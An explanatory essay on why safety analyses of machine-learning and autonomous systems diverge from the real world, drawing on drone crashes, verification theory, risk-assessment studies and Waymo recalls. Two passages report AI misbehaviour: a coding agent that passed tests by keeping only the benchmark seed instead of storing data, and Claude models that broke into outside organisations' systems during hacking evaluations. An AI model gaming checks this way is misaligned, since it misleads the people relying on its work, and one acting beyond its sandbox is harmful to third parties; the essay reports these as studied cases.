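# The gap between the modelled and the real operating world in safety analysis of machine-learning systems

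## What does a safety analysis describe, and how can the real world differ?

In a safety analysis, engineers work out how a system could harm people and what would prevent it, usually before the system enters service. Because they cannot examine the future, they examine a description made up of drawings, software, simulations, and the weather and users they expect. This description is the modelled world, and it never completely matches the real world in which the system runs. Most of the differences are harmless, but those that could change a conclusion about safety make up the gap. The gap has become harder to manage as engineers build machine-learning systems, whose behaviour comes partly from training on data.

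The same problem occurs in systems without machine learning, such as the British Army's Watchkeeper reconnaissance drone. Its crew send commands from a ground station, and an onboard computer moves the control surfaces according to rules that programmers wrote. Five Watchkeepers crashed between October 2014 and June 2018. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2019), in *Towards a Framework for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, pointed out that this loss rate was far above the one the safety analysis had predicted, and that the design model had not predicted how the aircraft behaved in operation.

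More losses followed. David C, who managed the aircraft for the Army for two years, counted seven of the 54 as missing or beyond economical repair by 2022 (*Written evidence submitted by Mr David C*). GPS World's *UK's Watchkeeper drone program nears the end* reports eight crashes. The fleet has flown nearly 4,000 hours since 2010, according to the British Army's *Uncrewed Air System* page, so on either count the Army lost roughly one aircraft for every 500 to 600 flight hours.

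Two of the accidents show how this can happen to a system that engineers have analysed at length. On 3 February 2017 the unmanned aircraft WK042 was testing its de-icing equipment in cloud off the Welsh coast when moisture blocked both airspeed probes. The flight software accepted the false readings and adjusted the aircraft's flight to suit them. The aircraft pitched up and down, stalled and spun into the sea from about 2,500 feet. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) found that WK042 had stayed inside every weather limit in its flight permit. It concluded that the design organisation, Thales, had probably overestimated the aircraft's ability to fly in cloud and rain. The software contained rules for discarding the readings of one faulty probe, but Thales's engineers in Britain did not fully understand those rules and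 had only partly analysed the data from earlier flights that could have helped them do so.

Seven weeks later the Army lost WK043. Its flight computer had two halves, Side A and Side B. Side B was meant to shadow Side A, and a monitor was meant to switch control to Side B if Side A failed. The monitor received only a "stay-alive" signal from Side B, which showed that Side B was running but not whether it was in flight mode or on standby. Before take-off two fault codes appeared together. They meant that Side B had no data link, so it never received the command to leave standby. WK043 had made at least eleven flights with both codes showing in the previous six weeks, and staff at the airfield had grown used to them. This time Side A failed in the air, probably because of a fuse or a capacitor (the main wreckage was never found, so the panel had to judge on the balance of probabilities). The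 monitor then switched control to Side B, which was still on standby.

The defence ministry's project team had recorded its belief, "with a high confidence", that its reviews had identified all the hazards of operating the system. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) found that the team had concentrated on the software inside each unit and had shown little understanding of how the units interact. The team's assessment did not mention what the monitor could not detect. It listed two protections against taking off with a fault: built-in tests, and pre-flight checks by trained staff who follow the maintenance manual. At the airfield, people telephoned an engineer for advice instead of consulting the manual. The investigators found a procedure for the two codes in the manual, and staff of both companies involved were surprised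 that it existed.

### Hazards, risk estimates and safety cases

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as "the computer in control cannot fly the aircraft" or "the car is heading for a person and is not braking". Whether harm follows depends on what is around the system at that moment, so analysts have to describe the surroundings as well as the machine. Hazard analysis is the search for such states and their causes. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) sets out the usual steps that follow: engineers estimate the risk of each hazard, devise protections, turn these into requirements, design and test the system against the requirements, and monitor it in service. An omission in the hazard analysis affects all the later steps, because engineers don't design protections or tests for a hazard that is not on the list.

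Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. A small calculation, with round numbers invented for the purpose, shows how an estimate can go wrong without any error in the arithmetic. Suppose that Side A of a computer like Watchkeeper's fails on one flight in a thousand, and that Side B, when needed, also fails one time in a thousand. If the failures are independent, the aircraft loses both sides on

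0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one flight in a million. Now let *q* be the share of flights on which Side B sits on standby and cannot take over. The chance of having neither side becomes

0.001 × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.001).

If *q* is one in ten, that comes to about one flight in ten thousand. The risk is a hundred times higher, although neither half of the computer has become any less reliable. The first estimate simply has no *q* in it, because in the modelled world ground crews do not launch an aircraft in that condition. (How well risk estimates have held up in general is a larger matter than one drone can settle.)

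Watchkeeper's safety argument relied heavily on safety integrity levels, which rate how dependable a safety function has to be on a scale from 1 to 4. The flight software was rated level 3. Even a deserved rating may not show what happens when one working unit misreads the state of another.

No system is free of risk, so developers in many industries use a safety case to argue that the risk is below what society will tolerate for a given use. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) adopts the common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for a lorry on a motorway therefore does not cover the same lorry in a town centre. The National Academies similarly say that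 the approach succeeds when the system operates in surroundings similar to those its designers considered. SACE builds this limit into the safety case by making one claim about operation inside the defined setting and another about what happens when the system goes outside it.

Operators can sometimes control the real world so that it resembles the modelled one, though nobody can do this for an ordinary street. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of London's Docklands Light Railway, an automated line with a good safety record. Physical barriers keep people off the tracks, and a signalling system controls every train movement.

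### What changes with a learned component

Watchkeeper's engineers misunderstood some of their own rules, but the rules existed and someone could have read them. A learned component, which is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, has no such rules to read. To build a pedestrian detector, for example, people collect many street images and draw a box around each pedestrian. A training program then adjusts a network's numerical settings until the network's output agrees with the boxes. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like, and nobody could do so in terms of pixels. McDermid and colleagues wrote in 2024 that with machine learning "the objectives are not directly defined".

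The training data are in effect the specification, and the National Academies stress that it will always be incomplete. For example, a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take 256 to the power of 10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Nearly all of these pictures are meaningless noise, but the meaningful ones still outnumber the examples in any dataset. Engineers therefore rely on smoothness, expecting an input between two training examples to produce an output between the two correct answers. This is hard to ensure for some learning algorithms.

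A network can also fit its training examples for the wrong reason. The National Academies describe a network that was meant to tell bears from dogs but used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. This kind of fault can exist even when every label in the data set is correct, because the examples don't rule out relying on the background.

Safety engineers set performance requirements for learned components, such as requiring a detector to find a stated share of pedestrians at a stated distance. But they check such a requirement by running the detector on test images, so the result holds for streets that resemble those images. A reviewer can compare the code of conventional software with a written description of what it should do, but can mostly check a learned component only against more examples.

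### Three worlds and five ways to differ

The framework that McDermid, Jia and Habli proposed in 2019 distinguishes the real world from the "world as imagined" and the "world as observed". The world as imagined is the modelled world, on which designers and analysts work. The world as observed consists of what sensors, logs and reports record once the system is running. Analysts first build the safety case from the modelled world, and evidence from the observed world can later confirm it or show that it needs to change. McDermid and colleagues suggested using machine learning to help check and update the safety case against this evidence, so that it could keep up as the system's behaviour evolves. Under this framework, analysts can compare the safety case only with a record of the real world.

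The idea goes back to the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who contrasted work as imagined with work as done. Work as imagined is how managers and procedure-writers suppose people do a job, and work as done is how people actually do it with the time, tools and information they have. In the Watchkeeper example, the manual describes work as imagined, and the telephone call to the engineer is work as done. McDermid, Jia and Habli extended the contrast from people's work to the entire system and its surroundings.

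They named five sources of mismatch between the modelled and the real world. The road examples here are simple so that readers can easily distinguish the five sources.

- *Assumptions* are things the analysts take as given about the system, its users or its surroundings. Engineers analysing a lane-keeping function might take it as given that the driver watches the road and will grab the wheel within a few seconds. After an hour of faultless steering, the driver may be looking at a phone.
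- *Framing or scoping* is the choice of which parts of the real world to consider at all. If the analysts of a driverless taxi look only at collisions, they leave out the fire engine stuck behind a taxi that has stopped in a narrow street.
- *Model fidelity* is how accurately a model or simulation predicts the behaviour it stands for. A simple model gives a car's braking distance as *v*²/(2*μg*), where *v* is the speed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *μ* the grip between tyre and road. At 50 km/h a grip of 0.7 gives about 14 metres. If the wet surface really offers 0.4, the car needs about 25. The analysts had thought of rain and included it, but they had the wrong number for it.
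- *Training data* can leave out or under-represent conditions that the learned component will meet. The National Academies show photographs of stop signs in ordinary conditions beside others taken in much harsher ones, and note that a system trained only on the first set would have difficulty with the second.
- *Uncertainty*, in this list, covers variation that nobody could have written down beforehand. A new kind of vehicle may come onto the market after the car's release. It can appear on a dry motorway at noon, well inside the car's operational design domain (the stated conditions in which a system is designed to operate).

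Real accidents seldom fall under only one of these headings. The loss of WK043 involved both an assumption about how ground crews treat fault codes and a scope that stopped at the edge of each unit. WK042 looks more like a failure of model fidelity, since the designers knew the aircraft would fly in cloud but misjudged how cloud would affect the probes. The headings are useful mainly because the problems under each one require different work. An analyst can check an assumption by spending a week with the ground crew, correct a braking model on a wet test track, or send someone to photograph stop signs in the snow. The analyst has no comparable way to study a vehicle that nobody has designed yet.

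Separate gaps affect observation, because a sensor can miss or misread an event and a log can fail to record it.

McDermid and colleagues presented the five sources as examples, so a mismatch that fits none of them would not count against the framework. The framework has been tried in a hospital study, but they had not yet applied it to an autonomous system when they published it.

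## Why can a correct analysis still be wrong about the world?

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, reported that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The command centre NORAD received the warning with a certainty of 99.9 percent, as Wright recounts in *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). The people who met to assess the threat did not believe the warning, because international tension was not particularly high, the warning system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar's signals back to earth, an effect the designers had not predicted.

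In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) used this false alarm to examine what a mathematical proof can establish about a computer system. In program verification, computer scientists write a specification, a formal description of what a program should do, and prove that the program always does it. Smith argued that such a proof would probably not have helped at Thule, because the designers would have based both the program and the specification on the same model of the sky. If that model omits the moon, the specification does not cover moonrise, and a program that meets the specification can still report the moon as an attack.

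Smith drew a diagram with the computer on the left, the world on the right and the model in between. Logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions relate to models, and program verification grew out of it. But Smith wrote that "we have no theory" of the relation between the model and the world. A proof of correctness therefore shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, agree. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" and to stop using the word "correctness".

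A specification can also fail to capture what its writer wanted. Smith's example is a program that splits a number C into two factors, with the specification "produce A and B such that A × B = C". A program proven to meet this specification can return 1 and 14 when given 14. If the programmer then rules out the number 1, the next version may return −1 and −14, and both proofs are valid. Smith still thought proofs very useful, because people have to state their model explicitly to attempt one, and they often notice such errors as they do.

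Smith used a contract for a refrigerator to argue that designers cannot anticipate everything, even if more careful ones would have thought of the moon. The buyer can specify an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, a price and a volume, but also relies on hundreds of properties that nobody writes down, such as that the refrigerator will not throw things across the kitchen when someone opens the door. The contract would also have to describe how the refrigerator will be used, since it will not stay at 6 degrees if the owner puts a running toaster inside. Smith also argued that simulation does not solve the problem, because engineers build simulations from models too. If they check a simulation against measurements, they learn about the world from the measurements.

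### A valid proof with a false assumption

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who study how engineers work out what software should do, published a framework in 1997 that separates the machine from its surroundings. In this framework a requirement is a condition on the surroundings, such as "no car hits a pedestrian". A specification, as Jackson explains in *The meaning of requirements* (1997), contains just enough for a programmer to build the machine without knowing anything more about the surroundings. What connects the two is a set of assumptions about the surroundings, or domain. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, write the connection as

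D, S ⊨ R,

where D stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirements. The symbol ⊨ means "entails": in every situation in which D and S are both true, R is true as well.

A small invented example shows how this works for a car that brakes automatically at a pedestrian crossing.

- R: the car stops before it reaches any person on the crossing.
- S: as soon as a person on the crossing is in the camera's view, the machine brakes fully.
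- D: anyone on the crossing comes into view while the car is at least 30 metres away, and full braking stops the car within 25 metres.

R follows from D and S. The person comes into view at 30 metres or more (by D), and the car starts to brake at that moment (by S). The car then stops within 25 metres (by D), which leaves at least 5 metres to spare.

Now suppose a van parked beside the crossing hides a child until the car is 15 metres away. The car brakes at once, as S requires, but the road is wet and the car needs the full 25 metres to stop, so it hits the child. The proof is still valid because it covers only situations in which D is true, and here D is false. An investigator who checks the program against its specification will find no defect.

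In the extreme case, two of the assumptions in D contradict each other. No situation can then make D true, so D and S together entail every requirement, including ones the car cannot meet. A very easy proof may therefore be a reason to recheck the assumptions.

S also causes trouble when a component is learned, because no written rule makes the detector report every person in view. Bennaceur and colleagues explored this with a braking system in a driving simulator. They wrote a grammar that combines pedestrian size, clothing, crossing direction and weather, and used an evolutionary search to generate scenarios from it. The car failed to brake properly in some scenarios with children, with people crossing from left to right, and with bad weather.

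Such a failure can be written as D′, S ⊭ R, meaning that under some other acceptable set of conditions D′, the same system S no longer meets the requirement R. Engineers can respond by changing the system, changing the requirement or restating the assumptions. When Bennaceur and colleagues found failures in extreme fog, they took them as a sign that the assumed conditions D needed tighter limits. Excluding fog from D makes the entailment true again, but it makes no one safer unless something also keeps the car off foggy roads. They also point out that their search covers only the features in the grammar, so it cannot show that no other failures exist.

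### Which gaps can engineers close?

This old problem now takes a new form with AI agents that write software. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose task was to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The new version handled about six times as many requests per second and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the values. The benchmark computed its test values from a starting number, or seed. The agent's program kept the seed and recomputed the values when the benchmark requested them, so it would have been useless with real data.

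Krentsel and colleagues analyse such cases with six symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the key-value store |
|---|---|---|
| *I* | What the people responsible want, much of it unwritten | A store that keeps whatever its users put in |
| *R* | The written requirements, which approximate *I* | Rules for answering requests, and a goal of high speed |
| *W* | The real world in which the program will run | Users who send arbitrary values |
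| *M* | The model of the surroundings, which approximates *W* | A test workload with predictable values |
| *P* | The program | The version that keeps only the seed |
| *E* | The evaluator, which accepts or rejects *P* | The correctness tests and the speed measurement |

The requirement gap is the difference between *R* and *I*. Here, nobody had written down that a store must store data, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they had not thought of it. The model gap is the difference between *M* and *W*, here between predictable and arbitrary values. Unpredictable test values would have defeated this shortcut, but the requirement would still have been missing, and another shortcut might have exploited its absence.

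The evaluation gap exists when *E* accepts a program that violates *R* in some situation that *M* does include, usually because nobody tested that situation. Engineers can close this gap in principle, because once *R* and *M* are fixed, a sound proof covers every execution that *M* allows, provided that the proof checker works. Teams have produced such proofs for real systems, including the operating-system kernel seL4. In the crossing example, a thousand test drives might miss a dangerous combination of speed and distance that D allows. The three-step proof covers every combination that D allows, but neither it nor the tests would reveal the parked van.

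Krentsel and colleagues argue that, in an open and changing world, engineers generally cannot prove that the model gap is closed. A proof would have to show that *M* contains every condition in *W* that could affect whether the program does what people want. Reasoning inside *M* cannot establish this, because it is a claim about what *M* leaves out. If engineers enlarge *M*, they face the same problem with the larger model.

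Testing a program in the real world can't fully replace a model, because many conditions are too numerous, slow, expensive or dangerous to test, such as a large power cut or a break-in by hackers, and some don't exist yet. Proving the program safe under a complete formal specification of the world still relies on a model, because the specification is itself a model. The world also keeps changing, partly because people behave differently once a new system is in use, so a model that is adequate today may not be adequate next year.

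This argument concerns what anyone can certify. A particular model might contain everything that matters, but its users would have no proof of this. Engineers can still improve the model, because every test on real hardware and every month of operation can reveal a difference between the model and the world that they then correct. Krentsel and colleagues therefore make it the goal to keep narrowing the gap.

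They allow an exception where people can state explicit limits for both the intention and the relevant world. Their example is an adder for 8-bit numbers that must output (*x* + *y*) mod 256. *M* can include all 65,536 (256 × 256) pairs of inputs and the fixed rules of Boolean logic, so engineers can certify that both gaps are closed for that one property. To cover a physical adder's speed, power draw or behaviour when it overheats, engineers would have to enlarge *R* and *M*, and each extension can introduce new gaps. Checking mathematical proofs is another exception, because the formal system is the relevant world.

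A car contains many adders, but the street is not a bounded setting of this kind, and even a computer laboratory may not be. Krentsel and colleagues report that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs of its Claude models and found three in which a model working on a hacking exercise reached the internet and got into the production systems of outside organisations. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a partner's test environment had a configuration error. *M* described an isolated network, while *W* contained an open connection.

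### Intentions that nobody can write down in full

In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) use "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend an autonomous system to do and what its specification states. Krentsel and colleagues would call this a requirement gap. However, Burton and colleagues trace it partly to the system's surroundings, which are too complex and changeable to describe in full. They also name the complexity of the system itself and the transfer of decisions from people to machines as causes.

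An incomplete description of the world leads to an incomplete statement of intentions because people cannot say in advance what they want in a situation they have not thought of. A human driver who finds an obstacle in the lane may break a traffic rule by crossing a solid line to get round it. The driver can decide this on the spot, but the designers of a driverless car have to decide beforehand what it should do. Krentsel and colleagues likewise find that to show the written requirements are complete, someone would first have to describe every relevant condition in the world, which would amount to closing the model gap.

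Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning only moves the difficulty of specifying a system's behaviour. A network can learn from examples what nobody can put into rules, so engineers no longer have to write the full specification, but they have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches the intention. To show why this is hard, Burton and colleagues imagine a detector that gives an object in one video frame an 83 percent probability of being a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives 26 percent for a human and 67 percent for a road sign.

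Their medical example is AI Clinician, a system that advises doctors on fluids and on drugs that raise blood pressure for intensive-care patients with sepsis. It uses 48 variables to assign a patient to one of 750 states, and its advice depends only on the present state, not on the patient's history. Doctors want to cure the patient. The developers had to turn this aim into something a computer could calculate, so the system looks for actions that will probably move the patient towards states with higher scores. Some of the fluid that a patient loses never appears in the electronic record. The system may therefore recommend more fluid when a clinician at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much.

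Burton and colleagues found that developers mostly narrow the semantic gap by restricting what the system does. For example, AI Clinician only gives advice, and a clinician makes the decision. But Burton and colleagues warn that busy clinicians may come to accept the advice without question, in which case the restriction would have little effect in practice.

### How far apart are the estimates of experts?

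These arguments show that an analysis can contain no mistake and still be wrong about the world, but not how large the error usually is. Some evidence comes from quantitative risk assessment, in which analysts assign probabilities to failures and combine them into an estimate of how often a system will harm people. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, searched for studies of whether such estimates are accurate and found very few.

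Serious accidents are too rare to provide much of a test of a safety analysis. Suppose analysts predict one accident in a million years at a chemical plant, and the plant then runs for forty years without one. If the true rate were a thousand times higher, at one accident in a thousand years, the plant would still have a 96 percent chance of running that long without an accident, so its clean record is almost no evidence for one figure over the other.

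Rae and colleagues looked at whether different teams reach the same answer. In benchmark exercises published between 1992 and 2009, several teams used the same source data on the same reference plants to estimate the likelihood of civilians dying from a gas release. Their estimates commonly differed by a factor of more than 1,000, and by as much as a factor of a million.

If one team expects such a release once in a thousand years and another once in a billion years, at most one of them can be close to the truth. A regulator with only one report cannot tell whether its estimate is close. Decisions often need far more precision than this. In a 1990 study by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the estimates for two of five reactors were a tenth of the safety target, so an underestimate of more than a factor of ten could have hidden a reactor that missed the target. Rae and colleagues concluded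 that quantitative risk assessment in general is unreliable, meaning that different analysts do not get similar results, and therefore cannot be accurate. They found no study that contradicted the benchmark exercises.

The conclusion applies to the practice as a whole, so a particular team may still have been right. Because the teams could choose their own methods, the exercises do not separate disagreement between methods from disagreement between people. They also do not show whether estimates tend to be too high or too low. Closer agreement would not have shown that the estimates were accurate, because teams that all leave out the same cause of accidents can agree and all be wrong. The results do not support assessing risk in words instead of numbers either, since Rae and colleagues think many of the same flaws are equally common there.

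Defenders of risk assessment often say that the fault lies with bad assessments, not with the practice itself. To help reviewers tell good assessments from bad ones, Rae and colleagues collected the flaws that critics and peer reviewers had reported and arranged them in a maturity model. To reach a given level, an assessment must be free of the flaws of every level below it.

| Level | Name | State of the assessment |
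|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unrepeatable | The record is too incomplete for a reviewer to reconstruct the work |
| 2 | Invalid | Errors in the analysis greatly outweigh the underlying uncertainty about the risk |
| 3 | Valid but inaccurate | Errors are probably about as large as that uncertainty |
| 4 | Accurate but challengeable | Competent people still disagree, because data or scientific knowledge run out |
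| Ω | Ideal | No systematic uncertainty remains, which nobody can achieve |

Several level 2 flaws are differences between the modelled and the real world. Analysts may work from a wrong or outdated description of the system, or assume that it is safe as long as it behaves as designed. They may overestimate how easily people or monitors will detect a problem, as happened with Watchkeeper, or how well a protection will work. They may use a model outside its valid range, or fail to report how much the result depends on an assumption. Rae and colleagues mention the Fukushima nuclear plant, which engineers had designed to withstand a tsunami of 5.7 metres. Modelling had suggested that a tsunami of 15.7 metres was credible, and a wave of 14 metres caused the accident.

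Wrongly assuming that failures are independent is classed as a level 3 flaw. In one real assessment, analysts put the chance that a mechanical containment system would fail when needed at 1 in 10⁷². They had assumed that its twelve restraining bolts would fail independently. Twelve independent bolts that each fail one time in a million would give this result, but a single cause, such as a batch of bad steel, could weaken all twelve.

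Other level 3 flaws concern what happens after the analysis is finished. In their report, the analysts may not ask anyone to track the assumptions, confirm the estimates by observation or keep the assessment up to date. Rae and colleagues checked their list of flaws against nine published peer reviews of real assessments, on subjects from reactors to gluten in food. The two flaws reported most often, each in six of the nine reviews, were that an assessment made no provision for confirming its conclusions by observation and that the analysts had ignored uncertainty about their own methods and models.

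Nine reviews are a small sample, and Rae and colleagues call the maturity model a hypothesis that still needs testing. They also note that the list may omit flaws that peer reviewers cannot detect. This matters a good deal for the gap, because a reviewer who reads the same documents as the analysts may also overlook the moon.

### Can an analysis help when its number is wrong?

George Apostolakis gave the best-known defence of quantitative risk assessment in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003). Apostolakis argues that analysts use it to understand how a system can fail and which failures matter most, and that responsible organisations never base decisions on the final number alone but combine it with traditional safety measures such as spare components and wide margins.

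Defenders of such assessments cite cases in which one revealed something new. Before the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, experts thought severe damage to a reactor core was extremely unlikely. The study estimated one such event in every 10,000 to 100,000 years of reactor operation, which was far more frequent than they had expected. It also identified a path by which radioactive material could bypass the containment building. At a chemical weapons incinerator in Tooele, Utah, analysts found that vapour could build up and ignite in an airlock. The plant was still under construction, so the builders added a vent.

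Engineers using a traditional method listed 313 failure scenarios for the space shuttle's power units and marked 106 as critical. In a later quantitative assessment, 20 scenarios accounted for 99 percent of the probability of losing the crew or vehicle, and two of those 20 were not among the 106.

These cases depend on the numbers to different extents. Once someone has pointed out the airlock, engineers can examine it and see that vapour collects there, whatever probability the analysts gave. The shuttle result depends more on the numbers, because the 20 scenarios deserve priority only if their probabilities are roughly right relative to those of the other scenarios. An error that affected all the scenarios equally would not change the ranking, but a cause of failure that the analysts left out would be missing from it. Apostolakis acknowledges that assessments handle some causes badly or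 not at all, including software failures, a poor safety culture and crew mistakes during an accident.

Apostolakis also answers critics who point to the shuttle's record. Some old studies put the chance of losing the vehicle as low as one in 100,000 flights, but by 2003 NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. If the old figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been less than one in a million. An early quantitative assessment, however, gave a range from one in 230 to one in 76. At one in 76, the chance of two or more losses would be more than 40 percent. So a quantitative assessment can sometimes be close to the observed rate, at least for failures frequent enough to check.

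Rae and colleagues accept that analysis can be useful when its final number is wrong, and suggest that several assessments with very different results might each teach engineers something. But they find no evidence that quantification does more for safety than cheaper methods would. Analysts believe it does, but nobody has compared similar projects with and without it. Apostolakis's cases show that assessments have uncovered real dangers, but not whether the same people would have found them by spending the time on something else.

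### Is it trivial that every model is incomplete?

In *Limiting Program Verification*, Peter Ladkin objected to Smith's claim that all computer systems rest on models. If "building a model" just means describing something, Ladkin argued, the claim is "uninterestingly true". If it means building an imperfect imitation, like a scale model of an aircraft, the claim is false. Every description leaves something out, but that need not make it inaccurate, since "my jacket is red" is true or false whatever the size of the jacket. Ladkin thought that for programs that perform pure mathematics, a proof can establish everything down to the hardware.

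Ladkin also used an argument from the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley. If people had access to the world only through models, they could never find out whether a model resembles it. But they evidently can compare a scale model with an aircraft, so they must have some other access to the aircraft.

Much of this is right, and Smith had already conceded part of it. Smith allowed that mathematics is a special case, and wrote that all models differ from the world in indefinitely many ways, so only the relevant differences count. Ladkin accepted that for a missile-warning system or a machine that administers drugs, it may be impossible to establish exactly whether the system does what its users want. So the two disagree less about systems that can kill people than their language suggests. Ladkin proposed handling human operators with a conditional specification, which says that the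 system will meet its requirements if the operators do their part. This keeps the logic rigorous but moves the difficulty into D in the formula D, S ⊨ R, and Ladkin admitted that it may be hard to guarantee that the operators will do their part.

The statement that every model is incomplete is of little use to an engineer, because it applies equally to good and careless analyses and doesn't help find the omission that matters. The more specific claims have practical consequences. Krentsel and colleagues argue that extra reviewers, whether human or AI, add no evidence about the real world if they all work from the same requirements and the same model. A company that can fund either ten more such reviews or a month of trials on real streets can use this argument to decide between them. The contrast between the adder and the street likewise shows that the problem is worse in some settings than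 in others, and that engineers can sometimes choose a setting in which it is small. Competent teams with the same data have also disagreed by a factor of a million, which nobody could have predicted just from knowing that models are incomplete.

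## How do unstated assumptions enter an analysis, and how can they be found?

Engineers can check an assumption only after someone has noticed it. Many go unnoticed because they are true nearly all the time, and some become false when engineers change a different part of the system. This happened with Waymo's driverless taxis in 2025.

### The school-bus recall

American drivers have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo designed its cars to stop too. The cars also had a feature to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which included public buses and school buses.

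On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do, and by mid-September it had installed the release widely. With the new predictions, a car stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so it drove on to clear the way while the stop arm was still out.

Waymo described the defect in a filing to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then continued before the bus had retracted its arm. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour and knew of no collisions.

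The make-way feature had been in the software before August, and with the old predictions it caused no known trouble at school buses. The filing does not describe the prediction method in detail, but the assumption was probably something like "if the predictions show that this car is blocking a priority vehicle, the car should move". In the formula D, S ⊨ R, the prediction software belongs to D for the engineers who write the make-way feature, because they rely on it without controlling it. Colleagues who change the predictions can therefore make D false without changing the feature's code. The new predictions may have been more accurate on average, in which case a test of overall accuracy would have supported the release.

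After Waymo's fix, making way no longer overrides staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. If the fix works as described, the car stays stopped even when the prediction is wrong, so the assumption no longer matters.

The cars still depended on other assumptions. On 12 January 2026, after the fix, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus that was loading pupils and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, adds that five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

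In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had solved the problem, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

### What do engineers leave unwritten?

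Relying on the remote assistant's answer involved an assumption about *users and operators*, because the car could act safely on the answer only if the assistant read the scene correctly. Uber had similarly relied on the operator of its test car. Such assumptions tend to go unwritten because the person's task is described in a training manual or job description, which the people analysing the machine may never open. Asking how a trained colleague might get a simple question wrong can also seem unnecessary, or even rude.

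Assumptions about *other road users and staff* are often conventions that everyone in a trade follows without thinking. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, give the example of a drone that learns by trial and reward to avoid collisions. It may learn to turn left, which works in many situations, but the rules of the air require two aircraft meeting head-on to both turn right. If a human pilot obeys the rule and the drone turns left, they turn towards the same side. A pilot would probably not think to write down that the other pilot will turn right, and the drone's training may never have depended on it.

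Unstated assumptions about *sensors and hardware* often enter when software cannot measure the thing that matters and uses a substitute. The software on a Lufthansa Airbus A320 was supposed to allow reverse thrust only while the aircraft was moving along the runway, which it judged by whether the wheels were turning. When the aircraft landed at Warsaw on a runway covered in water, the wheels slid without turning. The software kept reverse thrust off for up to nine seconds, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, with injuries and loss of life. Ulfat-Bunyadi, Hatebur and Heisel (2017), in *Performing a More Realistic and Complete Safety Analysis*, point out that the system behaved as specified. On nearly every landing, the wheels turn while the aircraft is moving, so engineers can easily forget that these are two different facts.

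Hardware can also work correctly only if people use it in a certain way. In 1991 an American Patriot missile-defence system missed an incoming missile because small timing errors had accumulated while the system was running, and people were killed. In *Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems*, Harel, Aßmann and colleagues suggest that the design may have assumed frequent restarts.

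Assumptions about other software components get lost between teams. Interface descriptions usually state what data a component delivers, but often omit the conditions under which that data is reliable. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because two programs that exchanged numbers used different units.

A learned component's output can be accurate and still dangerous. Smith, Denney and Pai describe a lane-keeping system on a road where workers have removed or temporarily changed the markings. The network correctly measures the distance to an old line, and the car steers into the neighbouring lane. This can happen even when the safety analysts have listed altered markings as a danger, if the developers included too few examples in the training data. The analysts may assume that the developers have dealt with the danger, while the developers may not know that it is on the list.

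The *effectiveness of safeguards* gets little scrutiny because analysts list a safeguard as the response to a hazard, and once it is in the table, the hazard appears to be dealt with, as with Watchkeeper's pre-flight checks. In its recall filing, Waymo noted that the systems for detecting people and avoiding collisions still worked fully while its cars drove past the buses. Those systems reduce the risk, but how much depends on whether a car can detect a child stepping out from behind a bus in time to stop.

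Engineers also make assumptions about the *test set-up*, which they tend to regard as equipment and not as part of the system under analysis. For example, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins, across six runs, that resulted from an open internet connection during tests of Claude models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth break-in, from transcripts that the first review had missed. Anthropic blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding with the partner that had built the tests. When two organisations share a test, each can easily assume that the other has checked the connection.

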